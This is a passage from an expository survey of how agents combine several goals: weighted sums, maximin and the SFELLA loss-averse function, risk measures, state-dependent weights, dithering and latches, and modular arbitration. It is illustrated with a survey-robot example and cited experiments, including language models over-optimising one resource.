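No weight selects Scrub, although no other route dominates it. Suppose the routes are plotted on a graph, with danger along the bottom and cells up the side. If a ruler with a slope of w slides down the graph from above without turning, the first route it touches has the highest score. That route is always on the outer edge of the cloud of points, called the *convex hull*. Scrub is not on this edge. At its danger of 0.006, the straight line from Detour to Edge is at 5.67 cells and Scrub is at 5, so the ruler always reaches Detour or Edge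 before Scrub.

An engineer who wanted about 5 cells per trip therefore couldn't get them by adjusting the weight. At a weight of 332 the robot takes Edge and maps 7 cells, and at 334 it takes Detour and maps 4.

The gap does no harm if the robot can mix routes. Choosing Detour or Edge by coin toss gives an average of 5.5 cells and a danger of 0.0055, which beats Scrub on both counts. Over many trips, the robot can simply alternate between the two instead of tossing a coin. Hayes and colleagues report that, more generally, if an agent may mix policies at random, the policies that weighted sums can find are enough to build an optimal policy for any utility function that always counts more of a goal as better. This holds only if the function is applied to the averages.

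Mixing is not always an option. If the robot makes a single trip, it will map either 4 cells or 7, so an average of 5.5 doesn't help someone who needs 5. If a regulator caps the danger of each trip at 0.006, Scrub meets the limit but one of the two options in the mixture exceeds it. Hayes and colleagues add that patients would probably object to a doctor who chose their medicine at random, and that nobody should run a dam with a policy that might drain the reservoir, however good its other results.

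They also describe work on controlling a wet clutch, a part that has to engage both quickly and smoothly. One team combined the two aims in a single reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several utility functions with different settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the originals.

### Diminishing returns and the worst-off goal

Scrub can be the best route for an agent with a curved utility function. Suppose the client pays for at most 5 cells per trip. Edge and Crossing then earn no more than Scrub but are more dangerous, so Scrub is best for every weight below 200. Mixing routes no longer helps, because an agent that splits its trips evenly between Detour and Edge is paid for 4 cells on half of them and 5 on the other half, an average of 4.5 compared with Scrub's 5.

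A payment cap is an abrupt form of *diminishing returns*, where each additional unit adds less than the one before. Gradual forms are more common, and they make an agent favour balance. For example, an animal might have to choose between 10 units of food in the west, 10 of water in the south, and 4 of each in the east. An animal that uses a weighted sum never goes east. If the weights add up to 1, the east always scores 4, and one of the other sites scores at least 5 because one goal must have at least half the weight. If the animal adds the square roots of the two amounts, the east scores 2 + 2 = 4 and the other sites about 3.2, so it goes east without needing a threshold tailored to that site.

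*Maximin* goes further and scores each option by its worst goal alone. The east site scores 4 and the other two score 0. This protects whichever goal is doing worst but ignores how well the others are doing, so an option worth 5 on both goals beats one worth 4.9 on food and 1,000 on water.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas write in an earlier workshop paper, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, that maximin tends to choose inaction when there are many goals. If doing nothing scores zero on every goal, any action that slightly harms one goal scores below zero and loses to doing nothing. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of slightly harming each of 30 goals, independently. It has only a 4% chance of harming none of them, so a maximin agent would usually reject it, however much good it did.

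### A loss-averse curve

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas wanted something between maximin and a weighted sum, and proposed a function called SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion). It transforms the score x on each goal and then adds up the results:

- f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero
- f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

Gains count for less and less as they grow, while losses count for more and more. The formula implies these exchange rates:

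| Loss on one goal | Its utility | Gain on another goal that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | −6.4 | 594 |
| 3 | −19.1 | about 194 million |

SFELLA therefore treats small losses much as a weighted sum would, but rules out large losses almost absolutely. The shift between the two is gradual, with no threshold at which behaviour jumps.

Smith and colleagues tested it on BreakableBottles, a task in which a program has to bring two bottles from one end of a corridor five squares long to the other. It can carry both at once, but then it has a 10% chance on each square of dropping one, which breaks. The program earned 25 points for each bottle delivered and lost a point for each step. A separate score penalised it for bottles on the floor. The researchers evaluated it on a third measure, which it was not given and which deducted 50 points for each bottle left there. Two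 of the other tasks were similar. In UnbreakableBottles, the program can pick up what it drops, and in Doors, it should close doors behind it. In the fourth task, Sokoban, it has to move a box out of its way without getting the box permanently stuck in a corner.

Each program practised for 5,000 rounds and then played 100 more without experimenting. The researchers repeated everything 100 times. The threshold rule put the penalty first, up to a set level, and the weighted sum gave both scores equal weight.

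| Task | SFELLA: learning / after | Threshold rule: learning / after | Weighted sum: learning / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 / 36.0 | 1.81 / 36.0 | 1.48 / 27.4 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 / 43.6 | 27.09 / 43.6 | 28.76 / 43.7 |
| Doors | 4.38 / 43.0 | 3.87 / 43.0 | −0.47 / 25.0 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 / 4.4 | 10.76 / 40.0 | −14.97 / −4.0 |

In BreakableBottles, SFELLA and the threshold rule ended up performing equally well, but SFELLA did much better while learning. In some runs, the program with the threshold rule stopped improving at around round 2,000 and caught up only at around round 4,000. Smith and colleagues suggest that it did nothing useful whenever it picked up two bottles, because every action that would finish the task carried too much risk of breaking one. The difference matters for an agent that learns in the real world, where mistakes made while learning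 have real consequences.

To check whether smoothness was the reason, the researchers rounded the scores before applying SFELLA. With almost no rounding of the floor penalty, the average in BreakableBottles was 6.61. Rounding to the nearest whole number lowered it to 4.08, and rounding to the nearest 100 lowered it to 1.39, below the threshold rule's average.

SFELLA did badly on Sokoban because the penalty for moving the box had too little weight. When the researchers multiplied that penalty by 10, SFELLA reached 40 points after learning, the same as the threshold rule. Larger penalties also helped the weighted sum. With every penalty multiplied by 100, it scored 36.0, 43.6, 43.0 and 40.0 after learning, matching the threshold rule on all four tasks. During learning, it did better than the original threshold rule on every task, by margins that ranged from slight to large. Much of the weighted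 sum's poor showing in the table therefore comes from the weight it was given, not from adding the goals together. The new weight was chosen in hindsight, but the threshold had also been tuned to these tasks.

### Food, drink and gold

A second experiment by Smith and colleagues tested balance over time. The world had three squares, with food at one end, drink at the other and nothing in between. Collecting one resource used up the other. The weighted-sum agent stayed at one resource to avoid the penalty for crossing. The SFELLA agent went back and forth, as did an agent using MORE, an older function that scores each goal as −exp(−x). MORE also penalizes losses steeply, but its score can never rise above zero, so it gives almost no credit for large gains.

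The researchers then added a square where the programs could collect gold, which didn't run down while they did other things. When a visit brought 0.1 units of gold, both programs spent less than 0.1% of their time there. When it brought 1.6 units, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold and MORE spent 40, and SFELLA gave up only a little food and drink. MORE visited the gold less often once each visit brought more than a certain amount, because a few visits brought its score for gold close to the maximum.

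A cap on utility therefore keeps one goal from taking over, but it also makes the agent pass up an unusually good opportunity. The experiment can't show whether SFELLA's tendency to pursue gold is an improvement, because that depends on what the gold is for.

### Average utility or utility of the average

When the function is curved and results are uncertain, the agent's choice can depend on whether it averages before or after applying the function. Under maximin, the utility of an outcome is its lower score. Suppose one option is a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the other is a sure (4, 4). If the agent averages the scores first, the coin toss becomes (5, 5), which has a utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to the sure option's 4. If it applies the function first, both results of the toss have a utility of 0, so it prefers the sure option.

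The coin toss gives (5, 5) on average. The lower of those scores is 5, so the toss beats the sure option, which scores 4, on the *utility of the average*. But every toss leaves one goal at zero, so its *average utility* is 0 and the sure option wins. The two methods always agree when utility is a weighted sum.

Hayes and colleagues say the choice between average utility and the utility of the average depends on how people will use the policy. A commuter with a relaxed employer can be late on some days if early days make up for them, and so should judge a policy by the utility of the average journey. A commuter who pays a fine for each late arrival needs a policy that works every day, and should judge it by average utility. So should a patient who will have a treatment only once. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about average utility, but most work on learning agents with several goals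 uses the utility of the average.

Average utility is harder to learn because standard methods add the reward so far to the reward still to come, and a curved function of the total can't be split into those two parts. The program therefore has to remember what it has collected, as it does with a threshold.

Applying a curve to the average outcome instead of to each outcome can defeat the curve's purpose. For the client who pays for at most 5 cells, an even mixture of Detour and Edge averages 5.5 cells, so a program that judged the average would credit the mixture with the full 5, even though the robot falls short on half its trips. SFELLA has a similar weakness in the bottle experiments, where Smith and colleagues applied it to the program's estimates of its average future score. A 1% chance of losing 3 units is an average loss of 0.03, which SFELLA scores at about −0.03. Applying SFELLA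 to the actual outcomes before averaging would give −0.19, about six times as much. Loss aversion applied to averages therefore protects against policies that do badly on average, but much less against rare disasters. In an earlier essay, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list whether to transform individual rewards or learned values as an open question.

### Attitude to risk

Some designers prefer to set the agent's caution directly. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, do this with the *entropic risk measure*. For an uncertain cost z, it is

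(1/β) × ln(average of exp(βz))

When β is close to zero, this is the average cost. As β grows, the worst outcomes dominate. This measure ranks policies in the same order as average utility with an exponential curve, so it fits the four conditions above.

Their opening example resembles the survey robot's problem. A robot's goal is to explore three rooms as evenly as possible, but the passage to the third may damage it beyond repair. The robot should try the passage if β is near zero, but go back and forth between the two safe rooms forever if β is large enough.

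In the main exploration test, an agent tried to spend its time evenly across a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares were difficult terrain, where it could get stuck for a while. Its score measured how unevenly it explored, so lower was better. Over 128 runs, the nearly neutral agent (β = 0.001) averaged 0.167, but its worst run scored 0.93. The most cautious agent (β = 1,000) had a worse average, 0.30, but never scored above 0.48. It moved towards a corner with no difficult terrain and explored little else.

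Getting stuck in that test only wasted time. In another test, enemies could defeat the agent while it fetched two resources, and the more valuable one was near them. The two less cautious agents usually brought the more valuable resource home but were occasionally defeated. The most cautious agent was never defeated, but in 82% of runs it came back with nothing or with only the less valuable resource.

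When only one loss is possible, this kind of caution works like a larger weight. Suppose losing the survey robot counts as a loss of 200 cells. A risk-neutral robot takes Edge. A robot with β = 0.01 takes Detour, behaving almost exactly as if the loss were 640 cells. An observer couldn't tell from the robot's choice of route whether its designers had increased the penalty for an accident or made it dislike risk. The difference shows only when possible losses vary in size, because a cautious agent then gives extra weight to the largest ones.

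### How utility functions fail in unforeseen situations

A utility function responds to changes in the quantities it measures, such as a flood on Detour, but not to changes in how much those quantities matter. Suppose designers tune the weight at a site with a spare robot, where an accident causes only a delay, which counts as a loss of 50 cells. The robot then takes Crossing. The next site has no spare, so losing the robot counts as a loss of 500 cells. Crossing is now worth 10 − 25 = −15 and Detour 3.5, but the robot still takes Crossing because its formula has no term for the spare.

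A goal that is missing from the formula has a weight of zero. If the survey robot can take Edge along the hikers' path or just beside it, and the path offers a tenth of a cell more, it will always take the path. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls city traffic and treats pollution as a single total. Its designers might discover only from a map that the pollution is concentrated around a school, and would then have to split the goal in two. Ranked rules also ignore any goal that their designers leave out. Smith and colleagues hope that giving an agent many goals will limit the damage, since each would restrain the pursuit of the others, but they don't test this.

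A change of units can also make a weighted sum fail. If a software update switches the danger readings to per cent, Detour's 0.001 becomes 0.1. With a weight of 200, its score drops from 3.8 to −16, every route except Stay has a negative score, and the robot never leaves its base. A strict ranking would be unaffected, because changing the units doesn't change the order of the routes, though any threshold would need converting too.

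Curved functions are even more sensitive to units, because changing the units also changes how strongly the curve bends. Under SFELLA, a gain of about 5 makes up for a loss of 1, but if the same loss is recorded as 3, no realistic gain is enough. Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA for scores mostly between −3 and 3, but the scores in their test tasks varied far more. They predicted that it would cope better than the threshold rule when they rescaled the penalties, but the results were mixed, with SFELLA doing better in 5 of 16 cases and worse in 2. They say that choosing relative scales is unavoidable, and how to choose them well is still an unsolved problem. SFELLA also needs a zero point for every goal, because the same score can be a small gain or a large loss depending on what counts as normal.

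Finally, one goal's value may grow large enough to outweigh all the others, as when a faulty sensor reported 500 new cells on a route with a danger of 0.9. If the robot counts at most 10 cells per trip, that route scores 10 − 180 = −170 and the robot rejects it. With the same cap, the robot would also reject a real find of 500 cells on that route, just as MORE passed up the gold.

### Language models on balancing tasks

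Some goals, such as keeping body temperature near a target, can be overshot. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models respect such limits over many steps. They gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, several 100-step tasks, with ten trials per task. In one task, the model had to keep two independent levels near their targets while both drifted at random. In another, it divided 10 units per step between two resources with diminishing returns. After every step, the models saw their rewards, which correctly fell when they overshot a target.

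Both models largely managed to keep a single level on target. With two, they often started well and then increased one of them far too much. In one trial, GPT-4o mini added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time to a level almost 11,000 above its target. In a trial with the two resources, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 to the end it put all 10 into the same resource. It finished with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. A hint that it was important to balance the two helped a good deal, though not always.

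Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety* that training may combine a model's goals by simple addition, which would favour concentrating on one. They also suggest that the models imitate their own recent actions. The second explanation fits the examples better, because an agent that added up its goals would have no reason to balance them for ten steps first, and amounts that rise by exactly 5 each time look like a continued pattern. The tests illustrate the failures but don't measure how often they occur, and they are weak evidence about current systems because much more capable models have since replaced the two tested. They do show that an agent can receive a properly curved reward and still not act on it.

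### A wrong weight and a wrong ranking

Suppose the correct weight on losing the survey robot is 200 cells, so that Edge is best, with a score of 5. The robot still chooses Edge with any weight from 75 to 333. Between 333 and 4,000 it chooses Detour, which scores 3.8 at the correct weight, so a designer who sets the weight almost twenty times too high loses only 1.2 cells per trip. With a ranking that puts safety first, the robot chooses Stay, and with one that puts mapping first, it chooses Crossing. Each of these scores 0. The rankings do as badly as the most extreme weights because they lead to the same choices.

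If the weight is wrong by some amount, the loss on any one choice is at most that amount times the difference in danger between the route chosen and the best one. Using a weight of 250 instead of 200 could lose at most 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 cells on a choice among these five routes, and in fact loses none. Thresholds offer no such guarantee. Lowering a danger limit from 0.01 to 0.0099 rules out Edge, so the robot takes Scrub instead and loses 1.2 cells, and an even smaller reduction would lose just as much.

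Small losses can still add up when the agent repeats the same mistake, as when the fixed weight of 200 made the robot lose almost three quarters of its map on a 1,000-trip mission. The guarantee covers errors in the weight but not errors in the measurements, such as an inflated cell count. A danger limit withstands measurement errors better. Designers who trust their measurements more than their judgement of priorities therefore have reason to prefer weights, and those who distrust a measurement can keep a limit as a backstop, set loosely enough that it seldom changes what the agent does.

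## Weights that change with the agent's state, and the cost of switching

A weight can be right at one moment and badly wrong at another, like the fixed danger weight of 200 cells on the survey robot's 1,000-trip mission. A robot can avoid this problem by recalculating the weight before each trip, based on the number of trips left, and using it to choose the route.

Other parts of an agent's state, such as its energy reserves or the assets it has to protect, can set its weights in the same way.

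### Need and opportunity

The simplest weight of this kind is a *drive* that grows in proportion to a deficit. In Tyrrell's first drive-based controller, the drive to find water was 0.95 times the animal's shortage of water, and the goal with the strongest drive determined the action. The simulated animal walked straight over good food whenever another drive was slightly stronger. It also tended to abandon sequences such as approaching a mate, courting and mating, because getting closer to the end did not strengthen the drive.

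The drive therefore has to reflect opportunity as well as need. Tyrrell shows with the example of food that neither adding the two nor multiplying them works in every case. Here both run from 0 to 1:

| Situation | Need | Food in sight | Need + opportunity | Need × opportunity | Need + need × opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, next to food | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starving, no food in sight | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
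| Fairly hungry, next to food | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With addition, a full animal next to food has a stronger drive to eat than a starving one that has to search. Multiplication leaves the starving animal with no drive to eat, so it never starts searching. The formula in the last column, which Tyrrell used for water, avoids both problems.

Multiplication fails here only because "food in sight" is a poor measure of opportunity. An animal that sees no food may still find some by searching. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) describes an agent that multiplies each need by the satisfaction it expects from a plan and adds up the results, so a plan that serves two needs gets credit for both. The agent also allows for the plan's chance of success. If a starving animal with a hunger of 0.9 has a 30% chance of finding a full meal by searching, the search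 scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and for an animal with no hunger it scores zero.

The size of a deficit can also be a poor measure of need. Tyrrell imagines an animal that is shorter of food than of water and could reduce its hunger faster than its thirst. It should still drink first if thirst would kill it sooner.

Exploration fits this scheme awkwardly. *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) describes a robot with three needs: thirst, hunger and curiosity. Each need changes with the time since an object last satisfied it, and its distance from a set point determines the strength of the robot's motivation to drink, eat or play. That may suit a robot that interacts with people, but unmapped ground doesn't become more valuable as time passes since the last mapping. A survey robot with such a curiosity need would take Crossing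 after a long run of cautious trips, regardless of what it could lose.

Konrad Lorenz's model of behaviour has a similar flaw, because unmet needs build up in it like water in a tank. Tyrrell could not keep the tank levels in line with the animal's actual deficits, and argues that only the present situation and the future should count. The time since an action matters when it affects the present or the future. For example, Tyrrell's animal had a drive to look around that grew over six steps, which makes sense because a predator may have arrived since the last look.

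### Taking the dangerous route when nearly empty

In *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model*, Girard, Filliat and colleagues tested weights that change in a simulated animal that had to choose between a long safe route and a short dangerous one. The animal's controller imitates the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain that many neuroscientists believe select actions. Each possible action has its own channel, which is inhibited by default. Needs and perceptions favour particular actions, and the controller releases the channel with the least inhibition. When the animal is moving, the controller can release several neighbouring directions at once and steer between them.

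The animal collects food in one kind of place and converts it into usable energy in another. Its need for food is the fraction of its food store that is empty. Its need to convert food depends on how little energy it has, but falls to zero when the store is empty, because there is nothing to convert.

The test took place in an arena of 10 by 6 metres with two feeding places. A dangerous area lay across the direct route to the nearer one. Without the dangerous area, the animal always went to the nearer place. With it, the choice depended on the food store:

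| Food store at the start | Short dangerous route | Long safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Half full | 2 of 20 runs | 18 of 20 runs |
| One tenth full | 13 of 20 runs | 7 of 20 runs |

The animal's fear stayed at 0.2 throughout, although real animals can learn to fear a place more or less. To plan its route, the controller multiplies the attraction of each feeding place by the need for food and subtracts 0.2 times the nearness of danger. When the store falls from half full to one tenth full, the need rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Both feeding places become 1.8 times as attractive, and the nearer one's advantage grows by the same factor. The deduction for danger stays the same, so danger affects the route relatively less when the animal is hungry, even though the controller has no rule for ignoring it.

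The experiment shows that a changing weight can reverse a choice, but does not show that the reversal happens at the right point. Girard and colleagues set the weights by hand and recorded which route the animal chose, but not whether its choices helped it survive.

The same controller also gives exploration a weight, which rises slightly when the animal needs something that isn't nearby. Besides exposing the animal to danger, exploring unmapped areas makes it less sure where it is. The more disoriented it is, the more strongly the controller steers it back to familiar ground, because a map made by a lost animal is unreliable. In a separate test, animals that built and used a map survived for a median of about four hours, roughly the time limit, compared with 82 minutes for those that could only approach what they saw or wander at random.

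### Learning the weights

Designers can also let a program learn how its weights should depend on its state. Liu, Tan and colleagues did this in a small game, described in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026). They call the learned weights "emotional preferences" because emotions also change which goals take priority. They don't suggest that the program feels anything.

The agent moves on a grid of nine squares containing a tree with one to four fruits and a box with one to three batteries. It starts with 6 units of energy and uses one for every action. Picking a fruit earns achievement points. Taking a battery refills the agent's energy, minus the unit used to take it. The game ends when the agent asks for help or runs out of energy. If it runs out, it loses 10 achievement points.

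Liu and colleagues first trained an inner program to act well for any pair of weights on achievement and energy. They then froze it and trained an outer program to set the weights based on the current situation. The outer program received one point for every step the agent survived and nothing for fruit or batteries.

They compared the learned weights with fixed weights and two hand-written rules. The energy rule put 90% of the weight on energy when the agent had 3 units or fewer, and 90% on achievement otherwise. The battery rule put all the weight on energy while any battery remained, then all of it on achievement. They also trained a separate program directly to survive, without weights. A harder version of the game added a danger zone. The averages for the basic game come from 200,000 games per method.

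| How the agent chose | Steps survived, basic game | Fruits, basic game | Steps survived, with danger zone | Fruits, with danger zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weights | 12.88 | 1.75 | 14.24 | 0.45 |
| Energy rule | 11.81 | 1.47 | 13.62 | 1.78 |
| Battery rule | 14.53 | 1.24 | 14.39 | 1.12 |
| Learned weights | 14.97 | 1.37 | 14.81 | 0.76 |
| Direct survival training | 16.00 | 0.09 | 16.26 | 0.03 |

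The best fixed weights in the basic game were one half each. Fixed weights do badly because the game has two phases. While batteries remain, the agent survives longer by collecting them. Once they are gone, every further step uses energy, so an agent that gives weight only to energy asks for help and ends the game.

This also explains why the energy rule did worse than the best fixed weights even though it responds to the agent's state. It responds to the wrong part of that state, the energy level, and low energy is a reason to look for batteries only if there are some left.

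The battery rule came within half a step of the learned weights, and the outer program seems to have learned much the same rule. In 93% of the situations where it put nearly all the weight on achievement, no battery was left. It also used intermediate weights, for example just before the agent took a battery.

Direct survival training reached the maximum that the rules of the game allow. An agent that takes each battery only when it is down to its last unit of energy survives 6 steps plus 5 per battery. That is 11, 16 or 21 steps with one, two or three batteries, and 16 on average if the three cases are equally likely. A designer could get the same result with the one-line rule "stay near the box and take a battery when one unit of energy is left." The game therefore shows that a program can learn useful weights without instructions, but not that the problem required learning.

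Liu and colleagues explain the remaining gap of about one step by the limits of the inner program. The outer program can choose only among actions that the inner program would take under some set of weights. They prove that

gap ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × ε × best possible score

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later count for slightly less. The experiments used 0.99, so γ/(1 − γ) is 99. The error ε is the gap between the best policy's choice and the closest choice the inner program offers, in the situation where that gap is largest. If ε is zero, the outer program can in principle match the best policy.

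Otherwise, the bound is a poor guide to the size of the gap. If the best policy always picks one definite action, and the inner program never offers that action in some situation, ε is 2, because the probabilities of two actions are each off by 1. The bound is then 198 times the best possible score, although the gap can't be larger than that score. Liu and colleagues predict that a richer inner program would narrow the gap, but leave testing this to future work. A likely cause of the gap in this game is that the inner program learned to avoid the penalty for running out of energy by asking for help. The agent asked for help in every game under the battery rule, in 64% of games with learned weights, and in only 3% after direct survival training.

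### The version with a danger zone

The harder game has 16 squares, two trees and one battery box, and the agent starts with 9 units of energy. Entering the centre of the danger zone destroys the agent at once, and each entry into a surrounding square has a 50% chance of ending the game. Those surrounding squares may contain batteries. The inner program now has a third goal, safety.

Putting all the weight on safety led to the shortest games, 9.40 steps on average. The best fixed weights put everything on energy, even though the agent then entered the danger zone about three times as often. As the outer program learned to survive longer, it also spent more steps in the danger zone. Avoiding the zone sometimes means giving up a battery, and running out of energy also ends the game.

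With all the weight on safety, the agent asked for help in 88% of games. Calls for help count as deaths in the survival figures, so the low survival rate mostly reflects these calls. For a robot that someone can rescue, calling for help might be the best choice.

Learned weights again had a small advantage, beating the battery rule by 0.42 steps and the best fixed weights by 0.57. The battery rule always gave safety just 5% of the weight and collected more fruit.

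### Dithering

An agent whose weights change with its needs can waste most of its time switching between goals. Suppose an animal is equally hungry and thirsty, and food and water are 10 steps apart. Hunger and thirst each rise by 1 per step, and a mouthful takes one step and lowers the matching need by 6. If the animal always serves its stronger need, it soon begins to repeat a cycle in which it reaches the water with thirst 6 points higher than hunger, takes two mouthfuls, and walks back to the food because hunger is now 6 points higher.

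Each visit takes 12 steps including the walk. The animal's needs rise by 24 points in that time and its two mouthfuls remove only 12, so it eventually dies with plenty of food and water within reach. It would keep up if it took at least five mouthfuls per visit. Five mouthfuls remove 30 points, which matches the rise over the 15 steps such a visit would take.

Ethologists call this *dithering*. *Desires and Motivation* (2020) points out that an agent which changes its motivation too often spends too much time seeking and too little benefiting from what it finds.

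Tyrrell's formula prevents much of this because it accounts for distance. Suppose food next to the animal counts as an opportunity of 1 and water 10 steps away as 0.2. The drive to eat is then 2 times hunger and the drive to drink is 1.2 times thirst, so the animal leaves only when thirst is about 1.7 times as strong as hunger. If both needs start at 50, it takes four mouthfuls of food and then eight of water, slightly more than it needs to keep up. When Tyrrell added opportunity to the drives, the dithering stopped.

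### When a switch repays its cost

Switching can take time for reasons other than distance. Suppose the survey robot needs different wheels for Edge and Crossing, and changing them takes time in which it could have mapped 5 cells. Its owners treat losing the robot as equal to losing 70 mapped cells when a spare is available, and 80 when the spare is on loan. The two routes score the same at 75, so Crossing is better by 0.2 cells at 70, and Edge is better by 0.2 cells at 80.

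If the spare comes and goes between trips, a robot that always picks the better route changes its wheels every time. It averages 1.35 cells per trip after deducting the cost of the wheel changes. If it stayed with either route, it would average 6.25.

A switch repays its cost when

gain per trip × number of trips the gain will last > cost of switching

With a gain of 0.2 cells per trip, the robot would need more than 25 trips to recover the 5 cells. If it expects each price to last 10 trips, the gain has to be more than 0.5 cells per trip. It should therefore change to Edge when the price rises above 87.5, change back to Crossing when it falls below 62.5, and keep its current wheels in between. If it knows it will have to change back after the 10 trips, it has to recover 10 cells instead of 5, and the limits move to 100 and 50.

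The best choice now depends on what the robot was already doing, but only because its past trips determine which wheels it has on.

*Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* (2026) gives a similar rule for an agent that can switch goals. In its example, keeping the current goal has a cost of 3 and the other goal has a cost of 1, so switching is worthwhile only if the penalty for it is below 2. The penalty also limits how often the agent can switch. For example, the survey robot could make at most four wheel changes on a budget of 20 cells.

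### Persistence without blindness

An agent doesn't have to calculate all this before every action. Girard and colleagues' controller feeds part of its output back into its input, which gives the current action a small bonus. Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues represent competing motivations as wells in a landscape. The agent's state tends to stay in one well until the landscape changes enough to move it to another.

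*The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* (Bryson, 2008) uses a *latch*, which works like a thermostat that switches on and off at different temperatures. A drive starts to control behaviour when it rises above an upper threshold and stops when it falls below a lower one. Between the two thresholds, the agent continues what it was doing.

A latch can make an agent too persistent. One of Bryson's simulated monkeys might lose its grooming partner when it was almost satisfied. It could then spend five minutes pursuing another partner and be satisfied after five seconds of grooming. The latch was still on, but under the switching rule the monkey no longer had a reason to persist, because it now had to travel whichever goal it chose.

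Bryson's solution is to let the agent reconsider its goals after such an interruption. *Flexible latching* (Rohlfshagen and Bryson, 2010) compares this flexible latch with a strict latch and with no latch, measuring how much time simulated animals had left for less important activities after meeting their basic needs. Both latches did better than no latch. Interruptions made the strict latch much less efficient, and the flexible latch recovered part of the loss.

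An agent that persists with one goal must still be able to drop it in an emergency. Bryson's controller checks its top-level goals many times a second, but below that level it checks only the plan it is carrying out. A monkey that is latched onto eating will therefore still flee from a predator. The controller also limits how often some goals can take control, so looking around for predators can have a high priority without taking up all the animal's time.

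The switching rule can produce such interrupts without a separate list of emergencies. Suppose losing the survey robot counts as losing 75 cells, and it has its Crossing wheels on when a storm raises the danger of Crossing from 0.05 to 0.25. Crossing then scores −8.75 and Edge 6.25. The difference of 15 cells is three times what the robot loses by changing wheels, so the change is worthwhile on the next trip alone. But the robot has to keep measuring the danger of Crossing while it is busy with something else, so an agent that avoids dithering by ignoring its other goals would miss the storm.

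Opportunities can also justify an interruption. Tyrrell gives the example of an animal that could catch prey or clean itself. Cleaning may be worth more at that moment, but the prey will soon be gone. The animal gets both benefits if it catches the prey first and cleans itself afterwards.

### How people stick with a goal

People persist with a goal even when switching carries no penalty. In *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025), volunteers played a game in which they collected three kinds of token. Only a complete set, usually of seven, earned points. In each round, players chose which kind to try for. One kind was easier to get than the other two, and the easier kind changed every 30 rounds. Players kept their tokens when they switched to another set, so they lost nothing by leaving one unfinished.

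Suppose a set takes seven tokens, and a player has four of a kind that appears 30% of the time and one of a kind that appears 70% of the time. Finishing the rarer set takes 3/0.3 = 10 more rounds on average, and finishing the more common one takes 6/0.7, or about 8.6, so the player should switch to the more common kind. In conflicts like this, people more often chose the set with the most progress. They also tended to return to that set after leaving it, so they weren't simply repeating their last choice.

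Some preference for a nearly complete set is sensible, because it may bring a reward sooner. To allow for this, Aenugu and O'Doherty compared people with a program that estimated how soon each set would be finished. People completed fewer sets than the program, especially when one kind of token was much easier to get than the others. In another version, the researchers told players how much easier one kind was to get, but not which kind. Players did better but still did worse than the program.

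Aenugu and O'Doherty explain the behaviour with *momentum*, the progress made towards a goal multiplied by the current rate of progress. In the example, the first set has a momentum of 4/7 × 0.3 = 0.17 and the second 1/7 × 0.7 = 0.10, so a player who follows momentum stays with the slower set. A model in which players learn the rate from experience predicted their choices better than the other models tested.

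Momentum is easy to compute and often gives the right answer. It makes people slow to abandon a goal, but they do abandon it if progress slows enough. It may work better outside the laboratory, where changing goals usually takes time or travel and half-finished work can spoil. The game had no such penalties, which makes it a good test of whether people persist too much without them, but a poor guide to how much people should persist when switching does carry a penalty. The game also involved no danger, so it can't show whether people would accept more risk to complete a nearly finished task.

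## Combining the recommendations of separate goal systems

A controller whose weights change has to take account of every goal at once, which gets harder as designers add goals. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single program for the whole task has to learn how to act in 25³ = 15,625 combinations of positions of the rabbit, food and wolf. If one program learns only about the food and another only about the wolf, each has 25² = 625 combinations to learn.

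A *module* is a part of the agent that rates actions by a single goal. The agent still needs a way to arbitrate between modules, because the move that the food module rates highest may lead to a wolf.

### Scoring every action before choosing one

In 1989 the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton proposed a network in which modules pass on scores instead of decisions. Tyrrell describes it as a hierarchy of simple units. Information about the agent's body and surroundings enters the units for broad goals, such as getting food. These units activate others for narrower tasks, which activate units for single actions, such as moving west. Ethologists such as Tinbergen had drawn similar hierarchies, but in his, one unit at each level usually suppressed the others. In Rosenblatt and Payton's network, any number of units can be active at every level. Selection happens only at the bottom level, where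 the agent takes the action with the highest activation.

Combining the recommendations lets the agent take compromise actions. In Tyrrell's drawing, an animal is south of a hazard. The food to the west has a value of 0.8, and the food and water to the east have values of 0.6 each. Suppose the animal is equally hungry and thirsty, and the hazard module assigns −1 to moving north.

| Move | Food module | Water module | Hazard module | Total |
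|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| West | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| East | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | **1.2** |
| South | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The animal therefore goes east.

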